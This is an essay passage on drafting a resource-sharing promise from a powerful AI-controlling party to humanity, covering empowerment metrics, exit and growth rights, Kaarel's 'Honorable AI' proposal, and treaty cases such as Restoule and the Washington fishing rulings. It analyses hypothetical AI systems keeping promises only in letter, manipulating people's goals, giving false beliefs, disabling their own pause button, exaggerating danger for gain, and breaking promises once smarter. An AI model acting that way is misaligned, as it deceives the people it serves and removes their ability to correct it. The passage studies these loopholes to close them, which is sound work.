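No formula of this kind can fully separate manipulation from education. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who hates her first piano lessons and later loves playing. A clause that allowed the lessons but not the conspiracy theories would have to refer to the kind of influence involved, or let someone judge each case.

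Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it. That is true among friends, but a friend usually has to stop helping when asked.

### Measuring autonomy as power

A drafter could also approach autonomy from the other side and measure how much people are able to do. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*:

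*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is a person's action and *S*′ is the state of the world that follows. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits we learn about the result from knowing the action, and "max" means the highest value over all ways of choosing actions. Someone with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all the buttons do the same thing, she has zero bits, as does a parliament choosing among ten budgets with the same effects.

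Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals, which they would have AI systems try to increase:

*W* = log₂ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *V*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

For each goal *g* a person might have, *V*(*g*) is the probability that she would achieve it, given her limited rationality and how others behave. The formula raises each probability to the power ζ, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals she picks has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she has a 50 percent chance of achieving each goal, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and she has 0 bits.

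In one simulated test, a locked door separated a person from part of a small grid world. In all five training runs, a robot that tried to increase her power learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of her way, without knowing where she wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, later derived a similar measure of power from axioms. Neither measure requires knowledge of what people want, so a commitment could use either without first settling what makes a life go well.

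The promisor could easily meet such a target by adding trivial choices. A free choice among a billion wallpapers counts for about 30 bits, while three yes-or-no choices about whether to leave home, whether to live with a particular person and whether to replace the government count for only 3. The total depends on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, but the list would then depend partly on who trains the model.

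The promisor could also justify offering people far fewer options by claiming that they are less rational than they are. People make more mistakes with a long menu, so Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how rational the chooser is. With ζ = 2, this gives about 19 options when β is 3 and about 2 when β is 1.

A high score also doesn't rule out manipulation. The formula measures what people could achieve for each goal they might have, but not how they came to have their goals. A promisor could leave every option open and still determine which one people chose. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about one another if this increased the total, and might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very useful to people.

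Increasing one person's power can reduce another's, so power measures also raise a question of distribution. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* by simulating a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way, and they trained it to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps. They tried 100 random layouts at each of four levels of ability.

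In 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted randomly. In one case, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did not benefit the user.

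Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less.

Simply adding up people's power would let a promisor make up for disempowering many people by giving a loyal few enormous power. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 formula limits this by subtracting 2<sup>−*W*</sup> for each person, where *W* is that person's power in bits. Someone with one bit of power, equivalent to a single yes-or-no choice, reduces the total by 0.5, and someone with none reduces it by 1. Taking away that last choice therefore lowers the total by 0.5, and giving unlimited power to someone else who has one bit can never raise it by more than 0.5. This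 protects a minimum for everyone, but one bit is very little, and the promisor could provide it by offering a choice between two wallpapers.

### Leaving people alone

The promisor could instead be required to stay out of people's lives. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has argued that boundaries such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border should be central to any theory of how agents treat one another. In his formal version, influence between a system's inside and its surroundings passes through the boundary. Some parts, such as the eyes, let influence in, and others, such as the hands, let it out. Anything outside that changes the inside by another route violates the boundary.

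A promisor that secretly rewired people's brains would violate this kind of boundary. But lies reach people through their ears, as all speech does, so a promisor could respect the boundary and still manipulate people unless the commitment also restricts what may pass through it.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on AI alignment, has suggested that, as a first approximation, an AI could show minimal kindness by strictly not intervening. It would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give it a fixed amount of computing power and let it run indefinitely. A better approximation would specify which outside influences could enter without corrupting the people inside. Nesov sees this as the main question for a theory of boundaries, or membranes. He also notes that isolation is not enough to keep people safe, since they can create their own dangers, as they are now doing with AI.

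A promise not to interfere is easier to word than a promise to help someone well. A drafter can list forbidden acts, such as entering a territory or sending messages into it, and an inspector can check whether they happened. To help someone well, the promisor must know what is good for her and, if its help will change her, whether to serve the person she is now or the person she will become. A promisor that stays away can avoid both questions.

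The easiest way for a promisor to stay out of people's lives is to neglect them. It could watch an asteroid approach and say nothing, or let millions die of a disease it knew how to cure. The welfare floor would forbid this, but it would also give the promisor a reason to intervene whenever it claimed that someone was about to fall below the floor. A drafter could let it help only when people ask, but they can't ask for a cure they have never heard of, and telling them about it would already influence them.

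A promise of non-interference can also protect a tyrant. If the commitment sets one boundary around a whole community, whoever rules the community can do what they like inside it. The promisor could arm a loyal faction, wait for it to take power and then fully respect the new government's independence. A boundary around each person would prohibit the tyranny, but somebody would have to enter the community to enforce those boundaries. It would also be unclear where a child's boundary ends and her parents' authority begins. Physically separating the community from the promisor would not protect its members from their own ruler.

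A clause that relies on distance more than on a definition of manipulation might read:

> The promisor and anyone acting for it shall deliver the share through an independent trustee. They shall not otherwise enter the promisees' territory, act on their bodies or minds, or send them messages, except to warn of mortal danger or to answer a question. Every message shall be true, and shall be no longer, and sent no faster, than a person could write.

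Inspectors can check most of these terms without deciding what manipulation is. The promisor could still choose whichever true answer had the effects it preferred, and it might be the only party able to recognise some deadly dangers. The clause would also do little for people whose ruler controls who may ask questions.

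## Rights to leave and to grow

People who live under such a ruler may need a way out more than they need truthful answers. A drafter could give them one, together with a right to become less dependent on the promisor:

> Any person may leave any arrangement made for them, and may extend their own abilities.

A right to leave lets people refuse a bad life at any time, so the promise need not describe a good life the way a welfare floor does. Someone who dislikes her arrangement can leave without defining what is wrong with it. *Exit, Voice and Technocracy* (2020) discusses a similar argument by the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, who holds that people can sometimes escape a social problem without knowing what causes it or how to solve it. A right to leave therefore suits promisees who understand much less about their situation than the promisor does.

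### What the option to leave is worth

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving in response to bad treatment, which he called exit, and staying to complain, which he called voice. If a bakery sells stale bread, losing enough customers will force it to improve or close, so exit can also help those who stay.

A case where this failed prompted Hirschman to write the book. Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly after many customers had switched to lorries, because the government covered its losses and the customers who would have complained most loudly had left. He also noted that rulers in Latin America had often encouraged their critics to go into exile.

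A promisor would be in much the same position as the railway. It doesn't depend on payments from the promisees, and it saves money whenever someone leaves without their share. It might even make its arrangements slightly unpleasant to encourage people to leave. A fine for each departure would reverse the incentive, but the promisor would then gain by keeping people from leaving. The safest rule is that the promisor neither gains nor loses when someone leaves, which means that leavers must keep exactly what they had.

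Nozick's "framework for utopia" relies on exit. People can found any kind of community and move to any other that will accept them. In the idealised version, communities compete for members, and each member receives about as much as she adds. Suppose a village of 100 people produces 1,000 units of food a year and would produce 988 without one member. A similar village would gain by offering her anything less than 12 units, so her own village has to give her about 12 to keep her.

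The right to leave protects people only while they have something to contribute. If machines do all the farming, a village produces as much without a given villager as with her, so competition between communities does not protect her. Another community might still take her in out of kindness, or for the share of resources she brings.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes furthest in relying on exit. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a good society as a collection of self-governing groups whose members have one basic right against their group, the right to leave it. He accepts that a person may lose a great deal by leaving, but thinks she can still be free to leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he writes that a right of exit also depends on its setting, including the position of the person who wants to leave and the society she would enter.

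Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right is empty for people without the means, knowledge or upbringing to use it. In many cultural and religious groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to see obedience as part of who they are. They are often the least able to leave, even though they have the most reason to. This also gives them less say in the group, because nobody has to take a threat to leave seriously.

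Okin's objection is even stronger against a promisor. An ordinary religious group controls its members' upbringing but not the country outside, whereas a promisor might control the schools, the roads and every place a leaver could go.

It might also cite the small number of departures as proof that people were content. Sharp (2023) explains in *The Right to Emigrate* that this would prove little. Staying counts as consent only if people know that it does and have an alternative that isn't extremely harmful to them, and emigrating often requires great sacrifices.

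### Five conditions for a real exit

To use a right to leave, a person needs somewhere to go, a way to get there, knowledge of both, property she can take with her and the ability to come back. If a clause omits any of these, the promisor can more easily keep the promise in letter only.

| Missing condition | Cheapest compliant performance |
|---|---|
| Destination | Open the gates onto a desert, or onto other arrangements that the promisor runs |
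| Transport | Let anyone leave a space habitat, but supply no ships |
| Information | Raise children without telling them that anywhere else exists |
| Assets that travel | Let people go, but cancel their share |
| Ability to return | Make every departure final, so that few people risk it |

States already leave out the first condition. By convention, citizens may leave their country, but no particular country has to admit them, and Lenard (2015) argues in *Exit and the duty to admit* that this produces injustice. *The Right to Emigrate* concludes that states have a collective duty to run a migration system that lets people leave in practice. In a sharing commitment, the better option is for the independent trustee to keep some land permanently open to everyone, so that people who leave don't also have to find a willing host. Requiring every community to admit anyone who asks is another option,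 but it would prevent communities from choosing their members.

Sharp argues that people have a particular interest in being able to leave the state that rules them, beyond their interest in having many places to go. Sharp imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then bans emigration. Canadians could move around a far larger area than before, yet the ban would seem just as objectionable in one respect as a ban in the old, smaller Canada. This counts against a promisor who says its arrangements are so large that nobody needs to leave them.

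Scholars disagree about how to meet the third condition. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) argues that schools should have the modest goal of giving pupils a reasonable ability to leave their community. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that policy should be directed at helping adults who want to enter the wider society, rather than at children. Helping adults gives the promisor no excuse to meddle in how families raise their children. But if the promisor runs the schools, help that starts in adulthood may come too late, so the commitment should at least let the trustee tell every child what other places are like.

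Canadian law shows how much the fourth condition matters. Hutterites, members of a Christian group who live in farming colonies, own their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled men a share of their colony's assets. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Federal Court of Appeal held that colony members were taxable on the subsistence they received but not on a proportional share of the profits. A colonist could spend forty years helping to build up a valuable farm and leave with nothing. The Hutterites have religious reasons for this rule, but a promisor could copy it to save money.

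The promisor could also charge people for leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began billing emigrants with degrees for their education, and it was already taking citizenship away from Jews who left for Israel. Someone unsure about leaving could not try it for a year and then return. Allowing people to return within, say, ten years would let them see what the alternative was like and tell those who had stayed.

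A right to leave doesn't help people if the promisor has removed their wish to leave, so it can't replace the clause against acting on people's minds.

### A well-kept enclosure

The second half of the clause concerns growth in what people can do, whether through education, better tools and institutions, or changes to their own minds and bodies. Animals in a good wildlife reserve have food, space, medical care and protection from hunters, but they can't understand the lease on the land or object when someone sells it. People who received one percent of everything but stayed at today's level of ability could be in a similar position, living well for as long as the promisor allowed it.

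The rights to choose among lots and to inspect records also depend on growth, because people can use them only if they understand the lots and the records. If the promisor's abilities double many times while theirs stay the same, they will gradually lose the use of these rights even though the wording hasn't changed.

"May extend their own abilities" is only a permission, so the easiest way to comply is to do nothing. The promisor could leave people free to learn but withhold the textbooks. It could also offer mental upgrades that run on its own servers, then switch the upgrades off whenever the users became inconvenient.

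A third method is more worrying because it looks generous. Kaarel, in the forum post *Honorable AI*, warns that a powerful AI could probably turn people into almost any kind of being by choosing which upgrades to offer. People might freely accept each upgrade when it was offered, and none would involve a lie. The promisor could decide what people eventually became, and every step would count as growth.

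### What growth conflicts with

Its own security gives a promisor an honest reason to limit promisees' growth. If promisees had one percent of the resources and the same technology, an ordinary war would be hopeless for them. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of modern combat, a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. A side outnumbered 99 to 1 would need units 9,801 times as good to fight to a draw.

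But this law doesn't hold for every weapon. An engineered disease or a self-copying AI might start with very few resources and still do enormous damage. The promisor could cite this to treat any growth as a threat, because a person who understands biology well enough to cure diseases may also be able to design one. A drafter could limit the exception to a list of particular weapons and have both sides inspect for them, instead of capping how capable people may become. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, and the promisor would want it to be long.

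Promisees also have reason to fear each other's growth. The first family to multiply its abilities a thousandfold could outwit or outbid everyone else, which would recreate on a small scale the imbalance the commitment was meant to deal with.

Even harmless growth eventually reaches the limits of a fixed share. One percent of the Sun's output comes to about 500 trillion watts per person, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A person who doubled her mind's power use each year would reach that limit in about 45 years. She could then keep growing only by becoming more efficient or by buying other people's shares, and the promisor might be the only party with energy to sell.

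### Power before wisdom

Growth could also go badly for the person who grows. Kaarel suspects that most people would make terrible mistakes if given many options for rapid self-improvement, and might end up regarding their friends and family as they once regarded ants. Kaarel thinks this plausible even for a random member of the most intelligent 1 in 10,000, at least without advice, though careful people could probably avoid it. A promisor that supplied every upgrade on the first day would be complying generously with the clause, but might leave few of the original promisees in a form they would have recognised.

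The obvious fix is to let growth happen in stages. Kaarel suggests that an AI should offer new technologies slowly enough for people to judge each change and decide together what they want. Communities should also always be able to live decently without dealing with the AI or anything derived from it. Someone who wants to grow more slowly than her neighbours could then join such a community.

If the promisor decides when people are wise enough for the next stage, it could fail them forever. Before 1965, officials in the American South could require would-be voters to pass a literacy test, and they used their discretion in marking it to turn Black applicants away. Colonial powers similarly argued for decades that their subjects were unready for self-government. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should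 never be a pretext for delaying independence.

Fixed dates would take that decision away from the promisor, but they leave open what each stage must contain, so the promisor could put everything useful in the last one. A rolling delay works better because it doesn't require a list of what to share at each stage. If the promisor must publish whatever it knew ten years earlier, and its abilities double every year, the promisees stay about a thousandfold behind while growing just as fast. That lead should reassure a promisor worried about its security. The promisees begin to catch up when the promisor's progress slows.

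With that pace of progress, ten years of delay would not protect anyone from being overwhelmed, so the promisees also need to be able to slow the flow themselves. The clause might become:

> Anyone may leave any arrangement made for them, keeping their full share, and may return within ten years. The trustee shall keep land open to everyone who leaves and take them there on request. The promisor shall teach the promisees whatever it knew ten years earlier, except how to make the listed weapons. The promisees may postpone any part of this for up to five years at a time.

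A promisor could still persuade a majority to vote for every postponement. It could also deliberately teach badly, and its intent would be hard to prove.

### When the promisor is the one who leaves

Kaarel's post proposes a deal in which the AI making the promise leaves, instead of the people it makes the promise to. People would first find or create an AI that is about as capable as a human and keeps its promises even in extreme situations. Before it had any power, they would ask it to promise to destroy all attempts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks) for a thousand years, and otherwise to affect human life as little as possible. It would also promise to then divide the universe into two halves with roughly equal resources, preferably so that the halves never interact, and leave for one of them with its kind.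 If it agreed, people would let it grow powerful enough to do all this.

Kaarel does not claim that anyone could carry out the plan before someone else builds AGI, and has no version easy enough for that. Its drafting is still useful because it avoids many of the problems above. People would stay at home, so they wouldn't need a destination or a ship, and nobody would have to define welfare for them.

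In a comment on the post, Kaarel explains why asking the AI to ban AGI and stay away is better than asking it to be nice. If the AI were asked to be nice, people would have to live with it more or less permanently, and their lives and values might no longer develop in a legitimate way. A ban on AGI is a more limited request that lets people develop in their own way. Kaarel imagines working for aliens under each promise, and can see the promise to be nice going wrong for the aliens in circumstances where the promise to ban AI and stay away would not.

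However, each of the proposal's terms can be read in a way that satisfies only its letter. An AI could prevent *attempts to build AGI* by keeping people too poor or ignorant to make any. One of Kaarel's alternatives is to destroy all computers, which leaves less to interpretation, but people might then build biological ones. The ban could also block human growth, because an AI could argue that a greatly enhanced human mind was itself an AGI. Kaarel's alternative includes an exception for people who grow smarter carefully, and the AI would have to decide what counts as careful.

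The phrase *as little as possible* needs both a baseline and a way of adding up effects. Monitoring what 8 billion people do with their computers would affect everyone slightly. Killing the few thousand people able to build AGI would affect far fewer people, so an AI that minimized the number of people affected would choose the killing. An AI that took the world on the day of the promise as its baseline might prevent any change for a thousand years. A drafter could forbid killing and coercion outright, then ask for the smallest effect among the remaining means.

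At the rate Ord gives, waiting the *thousand years* loses only about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. But if people still can't build AGI safely when the period ends, they can build it unsafely, and their protector will have left. The ban could instead last until the promisees decide to end it, but the AI might then have to wait forever for its half, and fewer AIs would accept the deal.

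*Half* is much more than one percent, and easier to divide fairly. Ord's reachable region is a sphere centred on Earth, so any flat cut through the centre gives both sides similar numbers of near and distant galaxies, and the promisor couldn't hand over only the outermost shell. Kaarel admits that the fraction doesn't come from a principled calculation. One commenter suggests that the AI should promise a fair division and work it out later, when it better understands what each side contributed to the deal. People might then receive only 1 percent if disaster had been 99 percent likely without the AI's help. Because the AI would be the one estimating that danger, it would gain by exaggerating it.

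*Never interact* is the hardest term to satisfy, and Kaarel makes it only a preference. If the halves touch, settlers near the border can reach each other for billions of years, until the expansion of space separates them. If both sides set out now at close to the speed of light, preventing either from contacting the other's settlements after arriving would require an empty zone between them two-thirds as thick as the maximum distance anyone can travel. This zone would be centered on Earth and take up about 48 percent of the reachable universe.

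Full separation would protect people from later manipulation or attack better than any rule about messages, because contact would be physically impossible. It would also end their ability to inspect the other half or to retaliate if the AI had cheated, so they would have to discover any cheating before the AI left. For instance, the AI might leave behind a small system that it did not count as one of its kind, and when people found it, they could no longer raise it with the AI.

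The AI might also change its mind as it becomes more intelligent. TsviBT, a commenter on the post, says he would probably break a promise to sufficiently horrible aliens once he understood more, and expects an AI might do the same to people. Kaarel replies that the task may not require much more than human intelligence, so the deal could limit how far the AI improves itself during the thousand years. Unlike the earlier clauses, which protected the promisees' growth, this one would limit the promisor's. Kaarel adds that the limit could cause trouble later if an AI that had kept to it found dividing the universe too hard.

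*Honorable AI* does not propose closing these gaps with longer wording. Kaarel thinks that any attempt to make the promise precise will produce something far from what people should have asked for, while a vague promise leaves plenty of room to get it wrong. Either way, the AI would have to do an extraordinary amount of interpretation to keep its word.

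## Rules of reading, and what courts did when the stronger party kept only the letter

Drafters can guide that interpretation by adding a reading rule:

> This promise shall be read as the promisees would have understood it.

The English philosopher William Paley defended a similar principle in 1785 with a story about the conqueror Timur. Timur promised the garrison of Sebastia, now Sivas in Turkey, that he would shed no blood if they surrendered. They surrendered, and he buried them alive. Paley argued that a person must keep a promise in the sense in which he knew the other side understood it. Timur knew that the soldiers expected to live, so on Paley's view he broke his promise.

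The reading rule excludes both the gas cloud and the sedated storage facility because nobody who heard a promise to devote one percent "to the benefit of humanity" would have expected either. The rule has a great advantage over a list of prohibited tricks, because the drafter doesn't have to foresee each one.

The phrase "would have understood" is the weak point. A promisor could raise a generation to expect very little and then consult them. Adding "at signature" prevents this, but 8 billion people would have understood the promise in different ways, and the promisor could adopt the least demanding version. On some questions, such as whether a digital copy of a promisee can collect her share, most people would have had no view. Easier still, the promisor could apply the rule itself and publish a scholarly opinion concluding that the promisees would have been satisfied.

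### Ways of looking past the words

One way courts deal with a party that keeps only the letter of an agreement is to ask what the agreement was for, which is easier if the parties stated it in a purpose clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), states must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in the light of its "object and purpose". A sharing commitment could state that its purpose is to let people who do not control advanced AI live well and independently. But a stated purpose can also narrow a promise, just as a guaranteed minimum of welfare can come to be treated as the maximum.

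American law adds a duty of good faith to every contract. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, counts "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" as bad faith, along with abusing a power to specify terms. English judges have been more reluctant to recognise a general duty. Even where the duty exists, it usually can't override a term the parties spelled out.

If a term remains ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. Insurance companies lose many cases this way. The rule could backfire for a sharing commitment if campaigners wrote the text and persuaded AI companies to sign it, because the companies could ask a court to read every ambiguity against the promisees' side. The commitment should therefore state that ambiguities will be read in the promisees' favour, whoever drafted it.

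Courts read treaties with Indigenous peoples under a rule very close to the one above. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court held that judges must read such a treaty as its Native American signatories would naturally have understood it, not by the technical meaning its words have for lawyers. The United States was far more powerful than the other signatories, its officials wrote the treaties in their own language, and it employed the interpreters. A promisor with advanced AI would have even greater advantages over the promisees, so the history of these treaties is probably the best available evidence of how well the rule works.

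### Four dollars a year

In 1850 the Anishinaabe of the northern shores of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded more than 100,000 square kilometres to the British Crown. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Crown had been licensing mines there without a treaty, and about 100 Anishinaabe protested at one of them in 1849.

The Crown usually paid about $10 a person each year for land, but the province was broke and officials thought the territory barren. Its negotiator, William Benjamin Robinson, offered annuities of about $1.60 a person under one treaty and $1.70 under the other. Shingwaukonse, the chief who led the Huron delegation, asked for $10. Robinson refused and told him that people who did not sign would receive nothing.

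To make up for the low payment, the treaties provided that the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time" if the territory ever produced enough for the government to raise it "without incurring loss". But the amount paid to each individual was not to exceed one pound a year, then worth $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

The Crown raised the annuity to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again, while it drew enormous wealth from mining and other activity on the land. By 2017 the two treaties had about 43,500 beneficiaries. At $4 each, the Crown could pay all of them for about $174,000 a year.

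The Superior Anishinaabe sued in 2001 and the Huron Anishinaabe in 2014. Ontario argued at trial that the Crown owed nothing more once payments reached $4, and that any further increase was entirely up to the Crown. The courts considered several readings of the clause.

| Reading of the clause | What the Crown owes above $4 a head | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete discretion | Nothing, unless it chooses to pay | Ontario, which later gave it up |
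| A collective annuity without a cap | An increase whenever the land's revenue allows, with the $4 limiting only what individuals receive | The trial judge and most of the appeal judges |
| A single annuity with a "soft cap" | An honest decision, open to review, on whether to pay more and how much | Two appeal judges and the Supreme Court |

What the Anishinaabe understood in 1850 was hard to prove. The court's only records of the negotiations were Robinson's diary and official report, and the chiefs' speeches are lost. Elder Rita Corbiere, who translated the treaties for the trial, found no exact equivalent for "graciously pleased". She translated it to mean that more would be given if the Queen "has a good heart and has a mind to do so", and testified that the Anishinaabe expected leaders to be generous.

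The Supreme Court concluded that the Anishinaabe had understood that the Crown would have a choice, but not that it could choose arbitrarily. Evidence of this understanding helped the Anishinaabe by ruling out the reading most convenient for the Crown, but it did not determine an amount.

### How the judges chose

The Supreme Court rejected complete discretion as a "legal impossibility" in a country governed by law. In *Restoule*, a commentary on the judgment, Bankes (2024) points out that this is a very public-law approach to a treaty, because all the cases cited for it concern the powers of public authorities. People relying on a private company's promise to share "at its discretion" could not count on the same treatment and would have to fall back on good faith.

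The judges also rejected the reading that would have been most valuable to the Anishinaabe, in which the annuity had no cap. No earlier treaty had divided an annuity into collective and individual parts. The Court thought it unlikely that a bankrupt province would have promised unlimited increases, or that Robinson would have left such a promise out of his diary and report. The trial judge had found that the treaties promised a "fair share" of the revenue, but the Supreme Court agreed with the appeal judges that this phrase came from the plaintiffs' lawyers and had no basis in the text or the historical record.

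Canadian law resolves doubts in favour of the Indigenous signatories, but the Court applies that rule only if a term is still ambiguous after judges have considered its wording and history. The Court had settled on the less generous reading before it reached that stage. Canadian judges also look for the *common* intention that best reconciles both sides' interests, which is why the province's poverty in 1850 counted against the promisees. If a sharing commitment adopted this approach, a promisor could argue that it could never have meant to promise so much. The drafter can avoid this by making the promisees' understanding decisive, as the reading rule above does, and by resolving doubts in their favour from the start.

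By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Ontario accepted that it had breached the treaties, but it argued that the clause only required it to consider an increase from time to time. That reading would have given Ontario another way to keep the promise in letter only, because a government could satisfy the duty by holding a short meeting every few years and deciding to pay $4.

The Court rejected this. It relied on the duty of diligent implementation, which requires the Crown to perform a promise in a way that pursues the promise's purpose. The Court had first recognised this duty in 2013, in a case about land that Canada promised to the Métis of Manitoba and then distributed slowly and badly. In the judges' view, the Crown had ignored the clause for well over a century and so had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'".

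### What the Crown has paid

The Superior plaintiffs claimed about $126 billion, roughly two-thirds of Ontario's annual revenue. The Supreme Court said the size of the claim did not affect its decision, but it did not let the trial court go straight to an award. The Crown had promised to make a decision, not to pay a particular sum, so the judges ordered it to negotiate and, if the talks failed, to set an amount within six months. The Crown then had to pay that amount even if a legal challenge was still pending.

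A court could review both the amount and how the Crown had reached it. The judges listed factors to consider, including how serious the breach was, how many Superior Anishinaabe there are and what they need, what the Crown had gained from the land after expenses, and the needs of everyone else in Ontario and Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada's formal order, *Judgment on Appeal* (2024), also awarded the First Nations their legal costs on a generous scale.

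The Huron group had already settled its past claims for $10 billion, paid half by Canada and half by Ontario, but the talks with the Superior group failed. According to SNnewswatch's *No deal*, the federal government kept its figure confidential but described it as "fair, just and honourable", echoing the standard the Court had set. Officials wrote in the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* that they had informed the 12 First Nations of the amount.

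The Crown's figure was $3.6 billion. The First Nations asked a court for almost $36 billion (CP24, *Judge affirms $3.6B treaty settlement for First Nations in northwestern Ont*, 2026). In March 2026 Judge Patricia Hennessy, who had found in 2018 that the treaties promised a fair share, left the Crown's figure in place because it "falls within the range of honourable results" (quoted in Burns, *Ontario court OKs $3.6B payment to settle treaty violation*, 2026). One of the 12 First Nations, Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg (2026), told its members that its 7.38 percent was secure and would earn interest from January 2025. That share is about $266 million.

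If the payments were divided equally among the beneficiaries counted in 2017, each person would receive about $334,000 in the Huron group and $266,000 in the Superior group. These sums are large compared with $4 a year, but they compensate for the past and do not set the future annuity.

If a court reviewing a discretionary promise accepts any amount within an honourable range, the promisor can save money by paying the lowest amount in that range. Here the range was wide enough for the Crown to pay a tenth of what the promisees sought, although their figure may have been too high. A drafter who wants more than the minimum should either state the share in the text or let the arbiter set it afresh.

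### From a right to fish to a supply of fish

The promise in the Washington fishing cases looked more definite. In 1854 and 1855 Isaac Stevens, governor of Washington Territory, negotiated treaties in which tribes gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at all their "usual and accustomed" places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". His interpreter explained the terms in Chinook Jargon, a trading language with a small vocabulary and simple grammar.

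Settlers found several ways to satisfy the words "in common". The Winans brothers bought land beside the Columbia River, installed fish wheels that scooped salmon out of the water, and kept Yakama fishers off the property. They argued that the Yakama had the same rights as other citizens, who could not trespass either. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1905, calling the result "an impotent outcome" to negotiations that had seemed to promise more.

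State officials later used rules that applied equally to everyone. On the Puyallup River, for instance, they banned net fishing for steelhead trout but allowed hook and line. Tribal fishers used nets and sport anglers used hooks, so the anglers got the entire run. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1973. Elsewhere, commercial boats could catch salmon at sea before the fish reached the tribes' traditional fishing places on the rivers.

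By then the federal government had sued Washington State on the tribes' behalf. In 1974, federal judge George Boldt ruled that "in common with" meant sharing equally, and that the tribes, who had been catching only a few percent of the harvestable fish, were entitled to the opportunity to take up to half.

The state mainly argued that the treaties gave each tribal member only an equal opportunity to compete with everyone else. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), reasoning that the tribes would hardly have given up their land for the chance to dip a net in the water alongside millions of other people. The Court largely upheld Boldt's division, but it counted fish caught on reservations and for ceremonies towards the tribes' half.

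They also used the treaties' purpose to limit the right, by the same kind of reasoning that had raised the tribes' share from a few percent to a half. The tribes were entitled to as much as they needed for a livelihood, "that is to say, a moderate living", and never to more than 50 percent. The treaties do not mention a moderate living. If a tribe dwindled to a few members or found other sources of support, a court could reduce its share.

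The tribes had won the right to half the fish, but Washington could comply with that split while the salmon runs shrank towards zero. Salmon hatch in streams, go to sea and return to breed. The state had built roads across many of these streams and carried the water under them through culverts, pipes that salmon often could not swim through.

In 2001 the tribes and the federal government asked the court to make the state fix its culverts. At the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, a judge asked the state's lawyer whether Washington could block every salmon stream flowing into Puget Sound without violating the treaties. The lawyer said it could. The judges called this view remarkably one-sided. They quoted what Stevens had told the tribes in 1855, "This paper secures your fish", and held that the treaties promised enough fish to support a moderate living.

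A 2013 injunction required the state to reopen most of the blocked habitat by 2030. The state now estimates the cost at several billion dollars. Justice Anthony Kennedy withdrew from the case because he had taken part in an earlier stage of it, and in 2018 the Supreme Court divided four to four. The tie affirmed the lower court's ruling but set no precedent for the rest of the country.

### A permanent home without a water supply

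Five years later, in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to infer a duty to secure water for the Navajo. The US Army had driven them from their land and held them for years at a camp with poor water. An 1868 treaty then let them return to part of their land as their "permanent home". The Navajo argued that nobody can have a permanent home in a desert without water. They wanted the federal government to assess their water needs and plan how to meet them.

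The Court held, by five votes to four, that the treaty reserved the Navajo a right to use the water their reservation needed, but did not require the government to take steps to secure it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, noted that the treaty gave the government many specific duties, such as building a schoolhouse and a blacksmith's shop and supplying seeds, tools and 15,000 sheep and goats. It made no comparable promise about water, and he thought judges should not "rewrite and update" the treaty to add one.

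Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the Navajo had asked for much less than the majority supposed. He thought they mainly wanted the government to identify the water rights it already held for them. The treaty's negotiators, he added, would have understood a permanent home to include water. He wrote that members of the Navajo Nation each use about 7 gallons a day for household needs, less than a tenth of the American average.

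Listing benefits in a promise carries a further danger. The majority treated a list of minor items as evidence that the government had not promised the major one. A drafter can reduce this risk by stating that the list gives only examples and by using verbs that require action. "Shall provide each promisee with clean water" gives a court more to enforce than "shall not deprive any promisee of water".

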